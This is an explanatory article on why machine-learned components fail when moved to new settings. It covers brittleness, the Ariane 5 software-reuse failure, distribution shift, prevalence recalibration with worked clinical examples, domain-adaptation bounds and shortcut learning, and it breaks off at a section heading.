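# Why AI components fail outside the conditions they were built for, and what this means for reusing them

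## What is a learned component, and when is it brittle?

A learned component is a part of a software system whose behaviour engineers have fitted to data instead of writing it as rules. Examples include the speech-to-text software on a phone, the program that marks suspicious areas on a medical scan, the vision system of a driverless car and the language model behind a chatbot. Engineers build and test each component for particular operating conditions, which include its inputs, users, location, surrounding software, permissions and limits. Organisations then reuse it under other conditions, because a new one costs money and the old one has good test results. Often it does not perform as well there as it did in the tests, and in a hospital or on a road the failure can injure people.

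### Fitting and testing

The eScience Center (2022), a Dutch institute for research software, describes a neural network as a function with a shape and parameters. In 3x² + 4x + 1, to take its school example, the shape is quadratic and the parameters are 3, 4 and 1. A network has a far more complicated shape and may have billions of parameters. Engineers choose the shape, and a computer finds the parameters from examples with known answers. Suppose a hospital supplies 8,000 chest X-rays, each with a doctor's verdict on whether the patient had pneumonia. A loss function measures how far the network's output lies from the verdict, and training adjusts the parameters, a little at a time, to shrink the average:

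average loss = (1/n) × Σ loss(F(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an X-ray, yᵢ is its diagnosis, F is the network and n is the number of examples. Nothing in the formula refers to lungs, so any set of parameters that makes the sum small is acceptable.

A large network can achieve a small loss on those 8,000 images by memorising them. Engineers therefore keep back some examples from the same hospital, say 2,000, and run the finished network on these, which is called the held-out test. If the network gets 1,800 of them right, its measured accuracy is 90%, and its long-run accuracy on further X-rays from the same source is probably within about 1.3 percentage points of that figure. This estimate is valid only if the new cases come from the same source in the same proportions and the engineers did not use the test images to choose between models. The accuracy is also an average, so a network could misread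 every patient in a group that makes up 2% of the total and still score 98%.

The test gives no basis for inferring how well the component would work at a second hospital. The first hospital, for which engineers built and tested the component, is the source setting, and the second is the target setting. Statisticians use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the two settings in how often particular inputs and correct answers occur together. There are several kinds of distribution shift.

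Accuracy also counts missed illnesses and false alarms together, though they matter differently to a patient. Suppose the component screens 1,000 people, 100 of whom have pneumonia. If it flags 90 of the 100, its sensitivity (the share of ill people it catches) is 0.90. If it leaves 810 of the other 900 unflagged, its specificity (the share of healthy people it clears) is also 0.90. Half of its 180 flags are then false alarms. In a clinic where only 10 people in 1,000 are ill, the same rates produce 9 correct flags and 99 false ones, and the staff may well stop looking at the flags.

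The component gives each patient a score and flags those whose score passes a cut-off that somebody chose. A measure called AUROC doesn't depend on the cut-off. It is the probability that the component scores a random ill person above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If two ill patients score 0.9 and 0.4, and two healthy ones 0.6 and 0.2, the ill patient has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, and the AUROC is 0.75. A component is well calibrated if, among 100 patients to whom it assigns a 30% probability of pneumonia, about 30 have it. Calibration can change while AUROC stays the same. If every score from a well-calibrated component is halved, the patients' ranking doesn't change, but the component now understates every risk by half.

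### Brittleness, an old complaint

Mary Cummings, an engineer who studies how people work with automated systems, writes in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (2021) that brittleness occurs when an algorithm cannot generalise or adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions. Her examples include a speech program that understands a New Yorker but fails on the same sentence from someone in Appalachia. A car's vision system can fail when snow covers part of a lane marking and the edges in the camera image no longer match the car's internal model, or when a branch hides part of a traffic sign that any driver would still recognise.

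Taken literally, the definition is too broad, because every tool fails under some conditions. In each of her examples, however, a person would have managed. Brittleness is therefore failure under a change in operating conditions that a competent person would cope with or at least notice. A car's camera is not brittle if it fails in fog that blinds every driver, but the car would be brittle if it kept driving through that fog at full speed.

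The examples date from 2018 and 2019, and Cummings attributed them to machine learning's general inability to reason top-down, which means using expectation to fill in what the senses miss. That explanation needs retesting on later models. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI into Weapons*, still lists poor handling of uncertainty and latent failure modes among the reliability problems of self-driving cars, and expects AI-enabled weapons to share them.

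Researchers were calling AI programs brittle long before neural networks became common. In the 1970s and early 1980s the most successful AI programs were expert systems, which applied rules that programmers had got from human specialists. MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised doctors on blood infections and meningitis, had about 450 such rules. According to McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert System Need Common Sense*, it scored better than practising physicians when people used it as intended, and about as well as specialists in bacterial disease. McCarthy still called such programs brittle, by which he meant that their builders could hardly extend them beyond their original scope and that the programs usually gave no sign of having reached their limits.

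McCarthy gives the example of a patient with the cholera bacterium in his intestines, for whom MYCIN recommends only two weeks of tetracycline. He remarks that the drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely be dead long before then. A doctor knows that the diarrhoea needs treatment too. MYCIN could not take this into account because its variables covered bacteria, symptoms, tests and drugs, but not illness or death. When a user named a bacterium discovered after the program was finished, MYCIN returned a message that the response was not recognised, which was inconvenient but harmless. The cholera case was dangerous because the input fitted the expected format, so MYCIN accepted it and recommended inadequate treatment.

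The builders of expert systems knew this. *Research on Expert Systems* (Buchanan, 1981) reported that the programs of the day typically contained little knowledge of their own scope and limitations, and gave users little help in judging whether a new problem was suitable. MYCIN did warn its user when too many facts about a case were missing. Missing facts are easier to detect than a case of the wrong kind for the program, because a programmer can count empty fields. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) observed that such systems often succeeded because their focus was narrow, which suggests that the narrow focus led to both the high scores and the brittleness.

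One proposed remedy for brittleness was to give programs broad general knowledge. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, described software as brittle when it meets problems its builders did not foresee. They argued that people handle such problems by falling back on more general knowledge. They therefore set out to enter a large stock of everyday facts and rules of thumb into a computer over the following decade. People now hope that general knowledge will make large pretrained models robust, though these models acquire it from text instead of having it entered by hand.

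How far rule-based systems resemble trained networks is debatable. *The Context Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, a column in *Communications of the ACM*, argues that both have the same inability to recognise the situation in which someone is using them. The column also claims that no expert system ever reached expert level, which seems to conflict with MYCIN's scores. The claim and the scores are consistent only if expertise includes recognising when one's rules do not apply, which MYCIN's examiners did not test. Cummings also finds brittleness in both kinds of system and doubts that combining them would remove it.

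### Four kinds of reuse

People reuse components in four main ways, and each disturbs the operating conditions differently.

- **Moving a component unchanged.** A hospital installs a pneumonia detector from another hospital, parameters and all. The component is the same, and everything around it may differ.
- **Fine-tuning.** This means further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data for a particular use. The second hospital might continue the detector's training on 500 of its own X-rays. The parameters start from their old values, which is why so few images can be enough, and they end up somewhere that the original tests did not cover.
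- **Joining a component to others.** A driverless car merges the output of cameras, radar and lidar, a sensor that measures distance by laser. Cummings points out that a new lidar obliges engineers to recalibrate and retrain all the algorithms that merge the signals. Each part can also be sound while nobody has specified what the whole should do.
- **Replacing the model under an existing system.** A firm swaps the language model in its customer-service assistant for a newer one and keeps the harness, the software that feeds the model context, runs its tools and carries out its actions. Here the surroundings stay put and the component changes.

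Replacement carries risks even though it can look like the safest of the four because the system already works. Cummings gives an example from conventional engineering. Versions of the Boeing 737 had flown for more than fifty years when the 737 MAX received new control software, and that long record encouraged the assumption that the software did not need to be treated as a new component. On NASA's nine-level scale of technological maturity, she places the airframe at 9 and the software at about 5 or 6. She argues that the system as a whole was only as mature as its least mature part.

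### Ariane 5: exact code in the wrong rocket

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5, a European rocket, veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. Engineers had written all of its software by hand, with no part learned from data, and could read every instruction. The accident therefore shows that reuse can cause failure even in the most favourable case.

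The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss of the rocket to its inertial reference system, which measures the launcher's attitude and movement and reports them to the main on-board computer. Ariane 5 carried practically the same unit and software as its predecessor, Ariane 4. One routine in that software aligns the unit before launch by working out which way is down and which way is north, and it gives meaningful results only while the rocket stands still. On Ariane 4, the engineers let it run for about 40 seconds into the flight so that the launch team could restart the countdown after a late hold without repeating an alignment of 45 minutes or more. They had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different preparation sequence and no use for the feature, but the project kept it for commonality with Ariane 4. The Board presumed that people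 thought it unwise to change software that worked well.

The routine calculated a value called horizontal bias, which depends on the horizontal velocity that the unit senses. The code then converted this value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold only whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. The engineers had checked for this hazard, found seven variables whose conversion could fail, and protected four of them. They left the other three, including horizontal bias, unprotected, partly to keep the computer's workload under a target of 80% and partly because they reasoned that these values were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. Ariane 4's flight path kept horizontal bias within the limit, but Ariane 5 accelerated harder at the start and built up horizontal velocity five times as fast.

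About 30 seconds after lift-off, the value became too large for its 16 bits and the conversion produced an error. The specification required the unit to shut down its processor after any such error. The back-up unit stopped first, and the active one, which had identical hardware and software, stopped about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason. Having two units would have protected against a broken part, but not against a mistake they shared. The active unit then transmitted a diagnostic bit pattern, which the main computer processed as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The launcher turned more than 20 degrees to the airflow, the boosters came away from the main stage, and the self-destruct system fired as designed.

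The unit had passed its own tests, which in most respects went beyond what Ariane 5 required. But the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of its specification, so nobody tested it against that trajectory. Simulations of the complete flight used software stand-ins for the real units. The Inquiry Board accepted the technical reasons for the stand-ins but still saw a definite risk in assuming that the unit's own qualification or its service on Ariane 4 had validated it. Investigators later ran the software on the recorded trajectory and reproduced the failure. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) announced remedies that included switching off the alignment routine after lift-off, ending the automatic shutdown and running real trajectories through the unit's electronics.

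### What learning adds

Ariane's engineers had not recorded their assumption clearly, but it was still easier to locate than the assumptions in a learned component. The Inquiry Board found no justification in the source code for leaving the variables unprotected. It judged that the mass of documentation had hidden the assumption from outside reviewers, although the partners had agreed on it. The assumption nevertheless concerned one named variable, one conversion and a limit that anybody can calculate. The Board could therefore recommend that the project identify every implicit assumption in its flight software and check each one against the restrictions on the equipment's use, which a patient team could do.

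Nobody can carry out that recommendation by reading a learned component. The eScience Center notes that a trained model may amount to gigabytes of numbers that only a machine can read. If the pneumonia detector depends on one make of scanner, that dependence is spread across its parameters. No engineer chose it, and no document records it. The hospital can usefully list the scanners, age groups and wards in its training data, but the list does not show which of these regularities the component uses. The component may also fail without raising an error. An X-ray from an unfamiliar machine has the right dimensions, so the detector returns a probability as usual, much as MYCIN returned tetracycline.

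*The Context Problem in Artificial Intelligence* concludes that designers must test a network thoroughly in the context where it will be used, because the common assumption that training in one context transfers to another is wrong. Some components do transfer, so the claim is too strong if taken universally, but it is a mistake to presume that a component will. Ariane's engineers could have found their error by testing with the one trajectory they already planned to fly, but a team that moves a learned component first has to work out which of the many differences between the two settings to test.

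## What can change when a component is moved?

A team can narrow that search by asking what its held-out test measured. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of each pairing of an input x with a correct answer y. The test figures carry over to the target setting, apart from sampling error, if P(x, y) is the same there. If it is different, the team needs to know which part has changed, because a remedy for one kind of change can be useless or harmful for another.

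The distribution splits into factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

P(x) is the frequency of each input, and P(y | x) is the probability of each answer given the input. P(y) is the frequency of each answer, which for a disease is its prevalence. P(x | y) is the frequency of each input among cases with the same answer.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y | x) does not. Suppose a bank trains a program to predict from income and debts whether a borrower will default, and then opens a branch in a poorer town. More borrowers there have low incomes, but a borrower with a given income and debts is as likely to default as before.

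In label shift, P(y) changes and P(x | y) does not. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a hypothetical pneumonia detector trained in August on data in which 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January, it flags 5% of the week's patients. Pneumonia has become more common, but infected lungs still look the same on an X-ray.

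In concept shift, P(y | x) changes, so the same input calls for a different answer. One user of a spam filter may report a newsletter as junk while the next user wants to read it. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) opens with the example of a spam filter and assumes that users generally agree on what is spam. Hospitals may agree less on what counts as pneumonia. If doctors at the second hospital diagnose it only after a laboratory test, some X-rays that counted as "ill" at the first hospital will count as "healthy" at the second.

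Label shift also changes P(y | x), so it is easily confused with concept shift. Lipton and colleagues point out that a cough is normally weak evidence of pneumonia but becomes much stronger evidence during an epidemic. Under label shift, a team can calculate that change from the change in prevalence and correct for it without new diagnoses. This calculation doesn't work for concept shift, so the team has to collect correct answers from the target setting.

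The direction of causation gives some guide to which shift to expect. Pneumonia causes the shadow on the X-ray, so an epidemic can increase the number of cases without changing how each one looks. Label shift is therefore a natural assumption. Income and debts help cause a default, so covariate shift is the more natural assumption for the bank. Neither assumption covers a change in P(x | y), which occurs when a new scanner produces different images of the same lungs or when the patients have a milder form of the disease. A second hospital may differ from the first in its scanner, its patients and its diagnostic rules at once.

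### Changes that a fixed dataset hides

A component is trained on cases from before it was in use, and its decisions can make later cases different. Saria and Subbaswamy (2019), in *Tutorial*, a guide to reliable machine learning, warn that a decision-support tool can change the practice it was trained on and create a feedback loop. They cite predictive policing. A program that forecasts crime from arrest records sends more patrols to the districts with the most recorded arrests, the extra patrols make more arrests there, and the next round of training data seems to confirm the forecast. In a hospital, acting on a correct warning can instead make it look wrong. If doctors treat flagged patients early and they recover, a later dataset will show the flagged pattern followed by good outcomes, and a component trained on it may learn that the pattern is harmless.

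A component's permissions can change while the data distribution P(x, y) stays the same. Suppose a language model drafts refund decisions that a clerk approves, and the firm then lets the software issue refunds without approval. On the first day, the share of wrong drafts is the same, but nobody catches them any more, and each one costs money. After a few weeks the inputs may shift too, as customers learn which wording gets a refund.

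New users can cause the same problem even if the software doesn't change. A hospital might install a pneumonia detector to decide which X-rays a radiologist reads first. A missed case then waits a few hours longer. If another department starts using the same scores to send patients home, a missed case goes untreated. Saria and Subbaswamy list this mismatch between a model's intended purpose and its actual use as an important source of error, and blame much of it on poor documentation. Measuring the distance between the two sets of X-rays could not reveal the mismatch, because the X-rays are the same.

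### One detector in two clinics

The earlier screening example, in which most flags became false once the disease was rare, was a pure label shift. If the same detector, with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90, is moved from a clinic where 20% of patients have the disease to one where 2% do, the expected results among 1,000 patients at each clinic are as follows.

| | Source clinic (20% ill) | Target clinic (2% ill) |
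|---|---|---|
| Ill patients flagged | 180 of 200 | 18 of 20 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 80 of 800 | 98 of 980 |
| Share of flags that are true | 180 / 260 = 69% | 18 / 116 = 16% |
| Share of unflagged patients who are healthy | 720 / 740 = 97.3% | 882 / 884 = 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |

The detector treats ill and healthy patients exactly as before. A smaller share of its flags are correct because the target clinic has a tenth as many ill patients and slightly more healthy ones who can be flagged by mistake. Accuracy stays at 90%, which conceals the problem. A program that flagged nobody would be 98% accurate at the target clinic.

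A rise in prevalence makes negative results less reliable. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) compares how an algorithm with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 performs in a population where 50% have the condition and in one where 90% do. The share of unflagged people who are healthy falls from 89% to 47%, so most unflagged people in the second population have the condition. The paper also distinguishes measures that depend on prevalence, such as accuracy and the F₁ score (a combination of sensitivity and the share of flags that are true), from those that do not, such as balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity). Measures that do not depend on prevalence are better for comparing sites, but a nurse who has to act on a flag needs to know how often flags are true at her own clinic.

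### Correcting a stated probability

A probability from the detector needs a similar adjustment, which is easiest to make using odds, p / (1 − p). By Bayes' rule, the odds that a patient is ill given their X-ray equal the prior odds, set by the prevalence, times a likelihood ratio. This ratio is the frequency of such an X-ray among ill patients divided by its frequency among healthy ones.

Suppose the detector is well calibrated at the source clinic and gives one X-ray a probability of 0.50, which is odds of 1. The prior odds there are 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25, so the likelihood ratio is 4. At the target clinic the prior odds are 0.02 / 0.98 ≈ 0.0204. The corrected odds are 4 × 0.0204 ≈ 0.082, and the corrected probability is about 0.075. A team can skip the likelihood ratio and multiply the old odds by the ratio of the prior odds:

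new odds = old odds × (target prior odds / source prior odds) = 1 × 0.0204 / 0.25 ≈ 0.082

*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker) gives a way to correct a classifier's probabilities when class frequencies change, for any number of classes. The method multiplies each class's probability by the ratio of its new frequency to its old one, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

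The correction can reverse a decision. Suppose missing a case of pneumonia is ten times as bad as a false alarm. If p is the probability that a patient has pneumonia, flagging the patient is worthwhile when 10p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above 1/11 (about 0.09). A patient with this X-ray should be flagged at the source clinic, where p is 0.50, but not at the target clinic, where p is 0.075. A team that doesn't correct the detector's outputs will flag the patient at both clinics.

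In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of omitting this correction. They trained networks on 30 public medical image tasks, including X-ray, endoscopy and microscopy, and drew test sets in which the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. Calibration generally worsened as the class frequencies moved away from those of the development test set. Cut-offs tuned on development data did not transfer to the new test sets, and the F₁ score differed from its development value by as much as 0.46.

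Temperature scaling, a popular recalibration method, did not solve the problem. It divides the network's raw scores by a single number. In a two-class task, the difference between the raw scores is the logarithm of the odds. This is 0 at a probability of 0.50, so dividing the scores leaves that probability unchanged, but the prevalence correction in the example has to subtract about 2.5 from the logarithm. Godau and colleagues therefore added a constant for each class, and fitted it on calibration cases weighted by the ratio of target to source prevalence. This kept the calibration error close to zero. On the 24 two-class tasks, it reduced the expected cost of the decisions by an average of 25% compared with no recalibration, when both kinds of mistake were weighted equally.

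These results are close to a best case. The method requires that P(x | y) stay the same, and the researchers ensured this by resampling held-back images from the same datasets to make their target sets. They say that validation on real data from the new environment is still indispensable. Of the 53 research works they checked that used any of the same datasets, only one explicitly mentioned recalibration, which suggests that few teams recalibrate at all.

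### When sensitivity changes too

The odds correction fails if the likelihood ratio differs between the clinics. The source clinic might treat people ill enough for a doctor to refer, while the target clinic screens people who walk in. Walk-in patients with pneumonia are likely to have earlier, milder disease and fainter shadows on their X-rays. Suppose an X-ray like the one above is only twice as common among the ill as among the healthy at the target clinic. The correct probability there is then about 0.04, but the formula gives nearly double that because it still uses the source clinic's ratio of 4.

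Medical statisticians disagree about how much this matters. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* recommends treating sensitivity and specificity as stable "for all intents and purposes", though it concedes that study design and population can change them. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* argues that the variation is widespread and can be large enough to affect practice. It reports that the likelihood ratio of a positive exercise test for coronary artery disease was 3.8 in patients with high systolic blood pressure and 17.0 in those with lower pressure. If 20% of each group had the disease, a patient who tested positive would have a 49% chance of having it in the high-pressure group and an 81% chance in the lower-pressure group.

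The same article cites a review of 23 meta-analyses in which, on pooled analysis, specificity fell by 0.1% to 0.5% for each percentage point rise in prevalence. If those are percentage points and the upper figure held for the detector in the table, specificity at the target clinic would be about 0.99 instead of 0.90, and 65% of flags would be true instead of 16%. This extrapolation is crude, but it shows how much the share of true flags depends on assuming that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, which cannot be checked from prevalence figures alone. That assumption is reasonable as a starting point for a quick calculation, but it is a poor basis for decisions about patients unlike the original ones.

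### Estimating an unknown prevalence

A clinic often does not know how many of its patients are ill, which is one reason why it wants a detector. Under label shift it can work this out from the flags. If π is the unknown prevalence, then

share flagged = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)

At the target clinic, the detector flags 11.6% of patients. Solving 0.116 = 0.9π + 0.1(1 − π) gives π = 0.02 without any new diagnoses. With more than two classes, there is a system of equations to solve. Its coefficients come from the confusion matrix, a table of how often the component gives each answer for each true class.

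Lipton and colleagues prove that this estimate converges on the true prevalence under three conditions. P(x | y) must be the same in both settings, every class in the target data must also occur in the training data, and the confusion matrix must be invertible. For two classes, this last condition means that the detector must flag ill and healthy patients at different rates. The detector does not have to be accurate or well calibrated, but a weak one makes the estimate imprecise because the calculation divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1. A small sample also makes it imprecise. Even with a divisor of 0.8, as here, 1,000 X-rays from the target clinic give a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, which is more than the prevalence itself. The clinic would need about 100,000 X-rays to reduce the margin to a quarter of a point.

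Saerens and colleagues propose a method that uses the probabilities instead of the flags. It starts from the source prevalence, corrects every patient's probability, takes the average as a new estimate of prevalence, and repeats until the estimate settles. They tried it on an artificial task with a network trained on equal numbers of two classes. When one class made up only 10% of the test cases, the method gave an estimate of 14.7% and the confusion matrix gave 18.1%. Although both estimates were too high, accuracy rose from 90.1% to 93.6% with the first and 93.1% with the second, compared with 94.0% with the true frequency.

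Neither method gives a warning when its main condition is false. Suppose prevalence at the target clinic is 2%, but a new scanner has lowered specificity from 0.90 to 0.85. The detector now flags 16.5% of patients, and the equation returns a prevalence of about 8%. The clinic would estimate pneumonia prevalence at four times its true value and raise every patient's estimated probability to match.

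### Importance weighting for covariate shift

The standard remedy for covariate shift is to count each source example in proportion to how much more common its kind is in the target setting. The weight is w(x) = P_target(x) / P_source(x), and the estimated error in the target setting is

(1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ) × [1 if the component is wrong on xᵢ, otherwise 0]

Suppose 20% of the first hospital's patients are over 70, and the detector is wrong on 15% of them and 5% of younger patients, for an overall error of 7%. At a second hospital, 60% of patients are over 70. Engineers can estimate the detector's error there by giving each older patient in the first hospital's test data a weight of 3 and each younger one a weight of 0.5, which yields 11%. They can also use these weights in the training loss so that the network fits older patients more closely.

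This works only if P(y | x) is the same at both hospitals. In the age example, patients in the same age group must also be otherwise alike across the two hospitals. Every kind of patient at the second hospital must appear in the data from the first. If the first treated no children, no weight can make up for their absence. The team also needs the ratio, which is easy to calculate for two age groups but hard for images, since no X-ray occurs twice. Large weights also make the estimate unstable. If people over 90 account for 1% of 2,000 test images and half of the second hospital's patients, each of those 20 images gets a weight of 50, and together they determine half of the estimate.

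*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that the covariate-shift condition guarantees little by itself. In one of its examples, the inputs are evenly spaced points on a line. The source setting contains every second point, all with the answer 0, and the target setting contains the points in between, all with the answer 1. No point has two different answers, so P(y | x) is formally the same in both settings. The two sets of points also look very similar if the spacing is fine. But the best simple threshold for the source data gives the answer 0 nearly everywhere and is wrong on almost the whole target set. The paper notes that the result would hold even if the two settings shared points, with each giving a very small probability to the points it now lacks.

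The same paper examines a method that reweights the source examples to resemble the unlabelled target inputs. The paper constructs pairs of tasks for which a team would see exactly the same data, but reweighting greatly improves the result in one task and makes it much worse in the other.

### A bound on the error in the target setting

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues asked what a team can guarantee without committing itself to one kind of shift. Their main result for a component trained only on source data, leaving out a term for sampling error, is

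ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The trained component is a function h that gives each input the answer 0 or 1. It belongs to a class H, the set of functions the engineers could have ended up with, such as those one network can compute under different parameter settings. The held-out test estimates ε_S(h), the probability that h is wrong in the source setting. The corresponding probability in the target setting is ε_T(h).

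The divergence d(S, T) measures how differently the two settings' inputs can affect members of H. For any two functions h and h′ in the class, find how often they disagree on source inputs and how often on target inputs, and take the difference. The divergence is twice the largest such difference over all pairs:

d(S, T) = 2 × max |P_S(h(x) ≠ h′(x)) − P_T(h(x) ≠ h′(x))|

This restricted distance ranges from 0 to 2 and depends on the hypothesis class H as well as on the data. Ben-David and colleagues restricted it because a distance that counts every possible difference between two distributions is needlessly strict and cannot be estimated accurately from finite samples. Estimating the restricted version takes only unlabelled inputs from both settings, provided that H is not too complex. To estimate a closely related divergence, one trains a classifier from H to tell source inputs from target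 inputs. The estimate is near 0 if the classifier does no better than chance, and 2 if it separates them perfectly.

The last term, λ, is the smallest total error that any single function in H can achieve on the two settings together:

λ = min over h in H of [ε_S(h) + ε_T(h)]

We call the function that achieves it h\*. If h is wrong on a target input, either h\* is also wrong or the two disagree, so h's target error is at most h\*'s target error plus their rate of disagreement in the target setting. By the definition of d, that rate is at most their rate of disagreement in the source setting plus ½ d(S, T). The source rate is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h\*), because h and h\* can disagree there only where at least one of them is wrong. Combining these inequalities proves the bound.

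With a source error of 0.10, a divergence d of 0.20 and a λ of 0.03, the error in the target setting is at most 0.23 and may be much lower. For a large network, the bound is often too loose to give a useful estimate of the error. If the class H is flexible enough to distinguish the two hospitals' scanners, d can come close to 2, and the bound then allows an error of 100%. The bound is mainly useful for showing which quantities must be small to guarantee a low error in the target setting.

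A team can estimate the first two terms from data it is likely to have, but not λ, which contains ε_T, the error against the correct answers in the target setting. Unlabelled X-rays do not supply those answers. *Robust Domain Adaptation* (2020) calls λ intractable in practice for this reason. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) lists a method for estimating it once some target labels exist, but a team with those labels can also measure its own component's error directly, which is what it wanted to know. People usually assume that λ is small, sometimes with good reason. If radiologists read images from both hospitals equally well by the same rules, at least one rule works in both places, although the network may not be able to represent it.

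Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give an example in which the first two terms are zero but the component fails completely. Source inputs lie evenly between −1 and 0, and the answer is 1 in the upper half of that range. Target inputs lie between 1 and 2, and the answer is 1 in the lower half. A rule that answers 1 between −½ and 1½ is right everywhere, so λ is 0. A common technique transforms the inputs so that the two settings look alike. Here, adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input puts both between 0 and 1 and reduces the divergence to 0. But each transformed value has opposite answers in the two settings, so any rule that is perfect on the source data is wrong on every target input, and λ has risen from 0 to 1. Nothing in the source labels or the unlabelled target inputs would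 reveal this change.

The problem extends beyond contrived examples. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) describes a lower bound on total error that applies whenever the answers have different frequencies in the two settings. The more closely a method aligns the inputs, the higher this bound becomes. A hospital that used such a method to hide the differences between two populations with different rates of pneumonia would therefore raise the minimum total error.

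### What unlabelled data cannot settle

In the example of the two clinics, we can assume for simplicity that the detector flags an X-ray exactly when it shows a certain shadow. At the source clinic, 26% of X-rays show the shadow. At the target clinic, 11.6% do, and nobody there has made any diagnoses yet. If the move is a label shift, prevalence has fallen to 2%, only 16% of flags are correct, and the detector's error rate is 10%. If it is a covariate shift, a patient with a shadow is as likely to be ill as before, so 69% of flags are correct, about 10% of patients are ill, and the error rate is 6%. Both explanations fit all the target clinic's data, and no number of additional unlabelled X-rays would show which is right.

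*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that even a team with perfect knowledge of the source distribution P(x, y) and the target's P(x) can determine an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy only if its assumptions about the shift leave exactly one possible P(y | x) in the target setting. Assuming covariate shift meets this requirement if the source data cover the target inputs, and assuming label shift can meet it too, but the two assumptions lead to different answers. No method of estimating accuracy can therefore be right for every kind of shift.

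Estimation can still work in practice despite the theorem. The same researchers propose a method that counts the target inputs on which the model's confidence exceeds a threshold set on source data. On a range of image and text benchmarks, it estimated accuracy two to four times as precisely as earlier methods. They add that it, like every such method, must fail on some shifts. Its success on benchmarks is evidence that it suits the shifts in those benchmarks, so a team still needs a reason to think its own shift resembles them.

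The assumption has to come from outside the two datasets, either from knowledge of how the cases arise or from some correct answers in the target setting. A few correct answers can be enough when the competing assumptions predict very different results. For example, if the target clinic follows up 20 flagged patients, it should find about 3 with pneumonia under label shift and about 14 under covariate shift.

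## Why do models rely on cues that fail elsewhere?

A difference between two hospitals harms a pneumonia detector only if the detector relies on whatever differs. Detectors often rely on cues other than signs of disease because training rewards doing so. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions, such as everyday use. The cue behind such a rule is also called a shortcut. It predicts the right answer in the source setting but has no stable connection to that answer.

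### How training rewards a shortcut

Suppose half the X-rays in a training set come from patients with pneumonia. A shadow appears on 80% of the ill patients' images and 20% of the healthy patients'. The hospital also has a portable scanner for patients too weak to walk to the X-ray department, which produced 90% of the ill patients' images and 10% of the healthy patients'. A rule based only on the shadow is right 80% of the time, compared with 90% for a rule based only on the scanner. If the two cues are independent among patients with the same diagnosis, the odds are 9 to 4 that the scanner is the correct cue when they disagree, so the most accurate rule ignores the shadow.

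At a second hospital that uses portable scanners for everybody, the scanner rule labels every patient ill. If half of them are ill, it is right 50% of the time, while the shadow rule is still right 80% of the time. The scanner rule would have scored higher than the shadow rule on a held-out test at the first hospital.

The reasoning holds more generally. Let c stand for the cues whose relation to the answer y is the same everywhere, and s for a cue whose relation to y depends on the setting. Under logarithmic loss, the usual loss for classifiers, the lowest average that any model can reach is H(y | c) if it uses c alone and H(y | c, s) if it uses both. H is the uncertainty that remains about y. The gain from adding s is

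I(y; s | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | c, s)

This is never negative, and it is zero only if s adds nothing to c. Otherwise, the best-scoring model in the source setting must use s. More X-rays from the same hospital don't change this, because they show the same association. A better view of the disease would leave less for s to explain.

Piratla (2023), in *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild*, uses the same division to explain why covariate shift can harm a model even though P(y | x) is assumed to stay the same. The relationship with y may be stable only for c, but training on a finite and probably biased dataset makes the model depend on s as well.

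### Ink on the skin

Doctors often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before they remove it. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) tested how this ink affects a network that recognises melanoma, a skin cancer. The network was approved as a medical device for the European market. The researchers used three sets of magnified skin images with 130 moles in each. Ink next to a harmless mole raised the network's melanoma score, and specificity fell significantly, meaning the network mistook more harmless moles for melanoma.

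If doctors mark worrying moles more often than others, a network could learn to use the ink as a sign of melanoma. This is the likely explanation, though it is inferred from the network's output rather than found in its training images. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images*, a later study, mentions a similar theoretical risk, that doctors may outline the more suspicious-looking lesions. The researchers still kept images with ink in their data. They thought the ink was probably less of a problem because every lesion in their study was a melanoma that needed removal. Whether a mark acts as a shortcut depends on how unevenly it occurs across the classes the network has to tell apart.

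### Chest X-rays from three hospital systems

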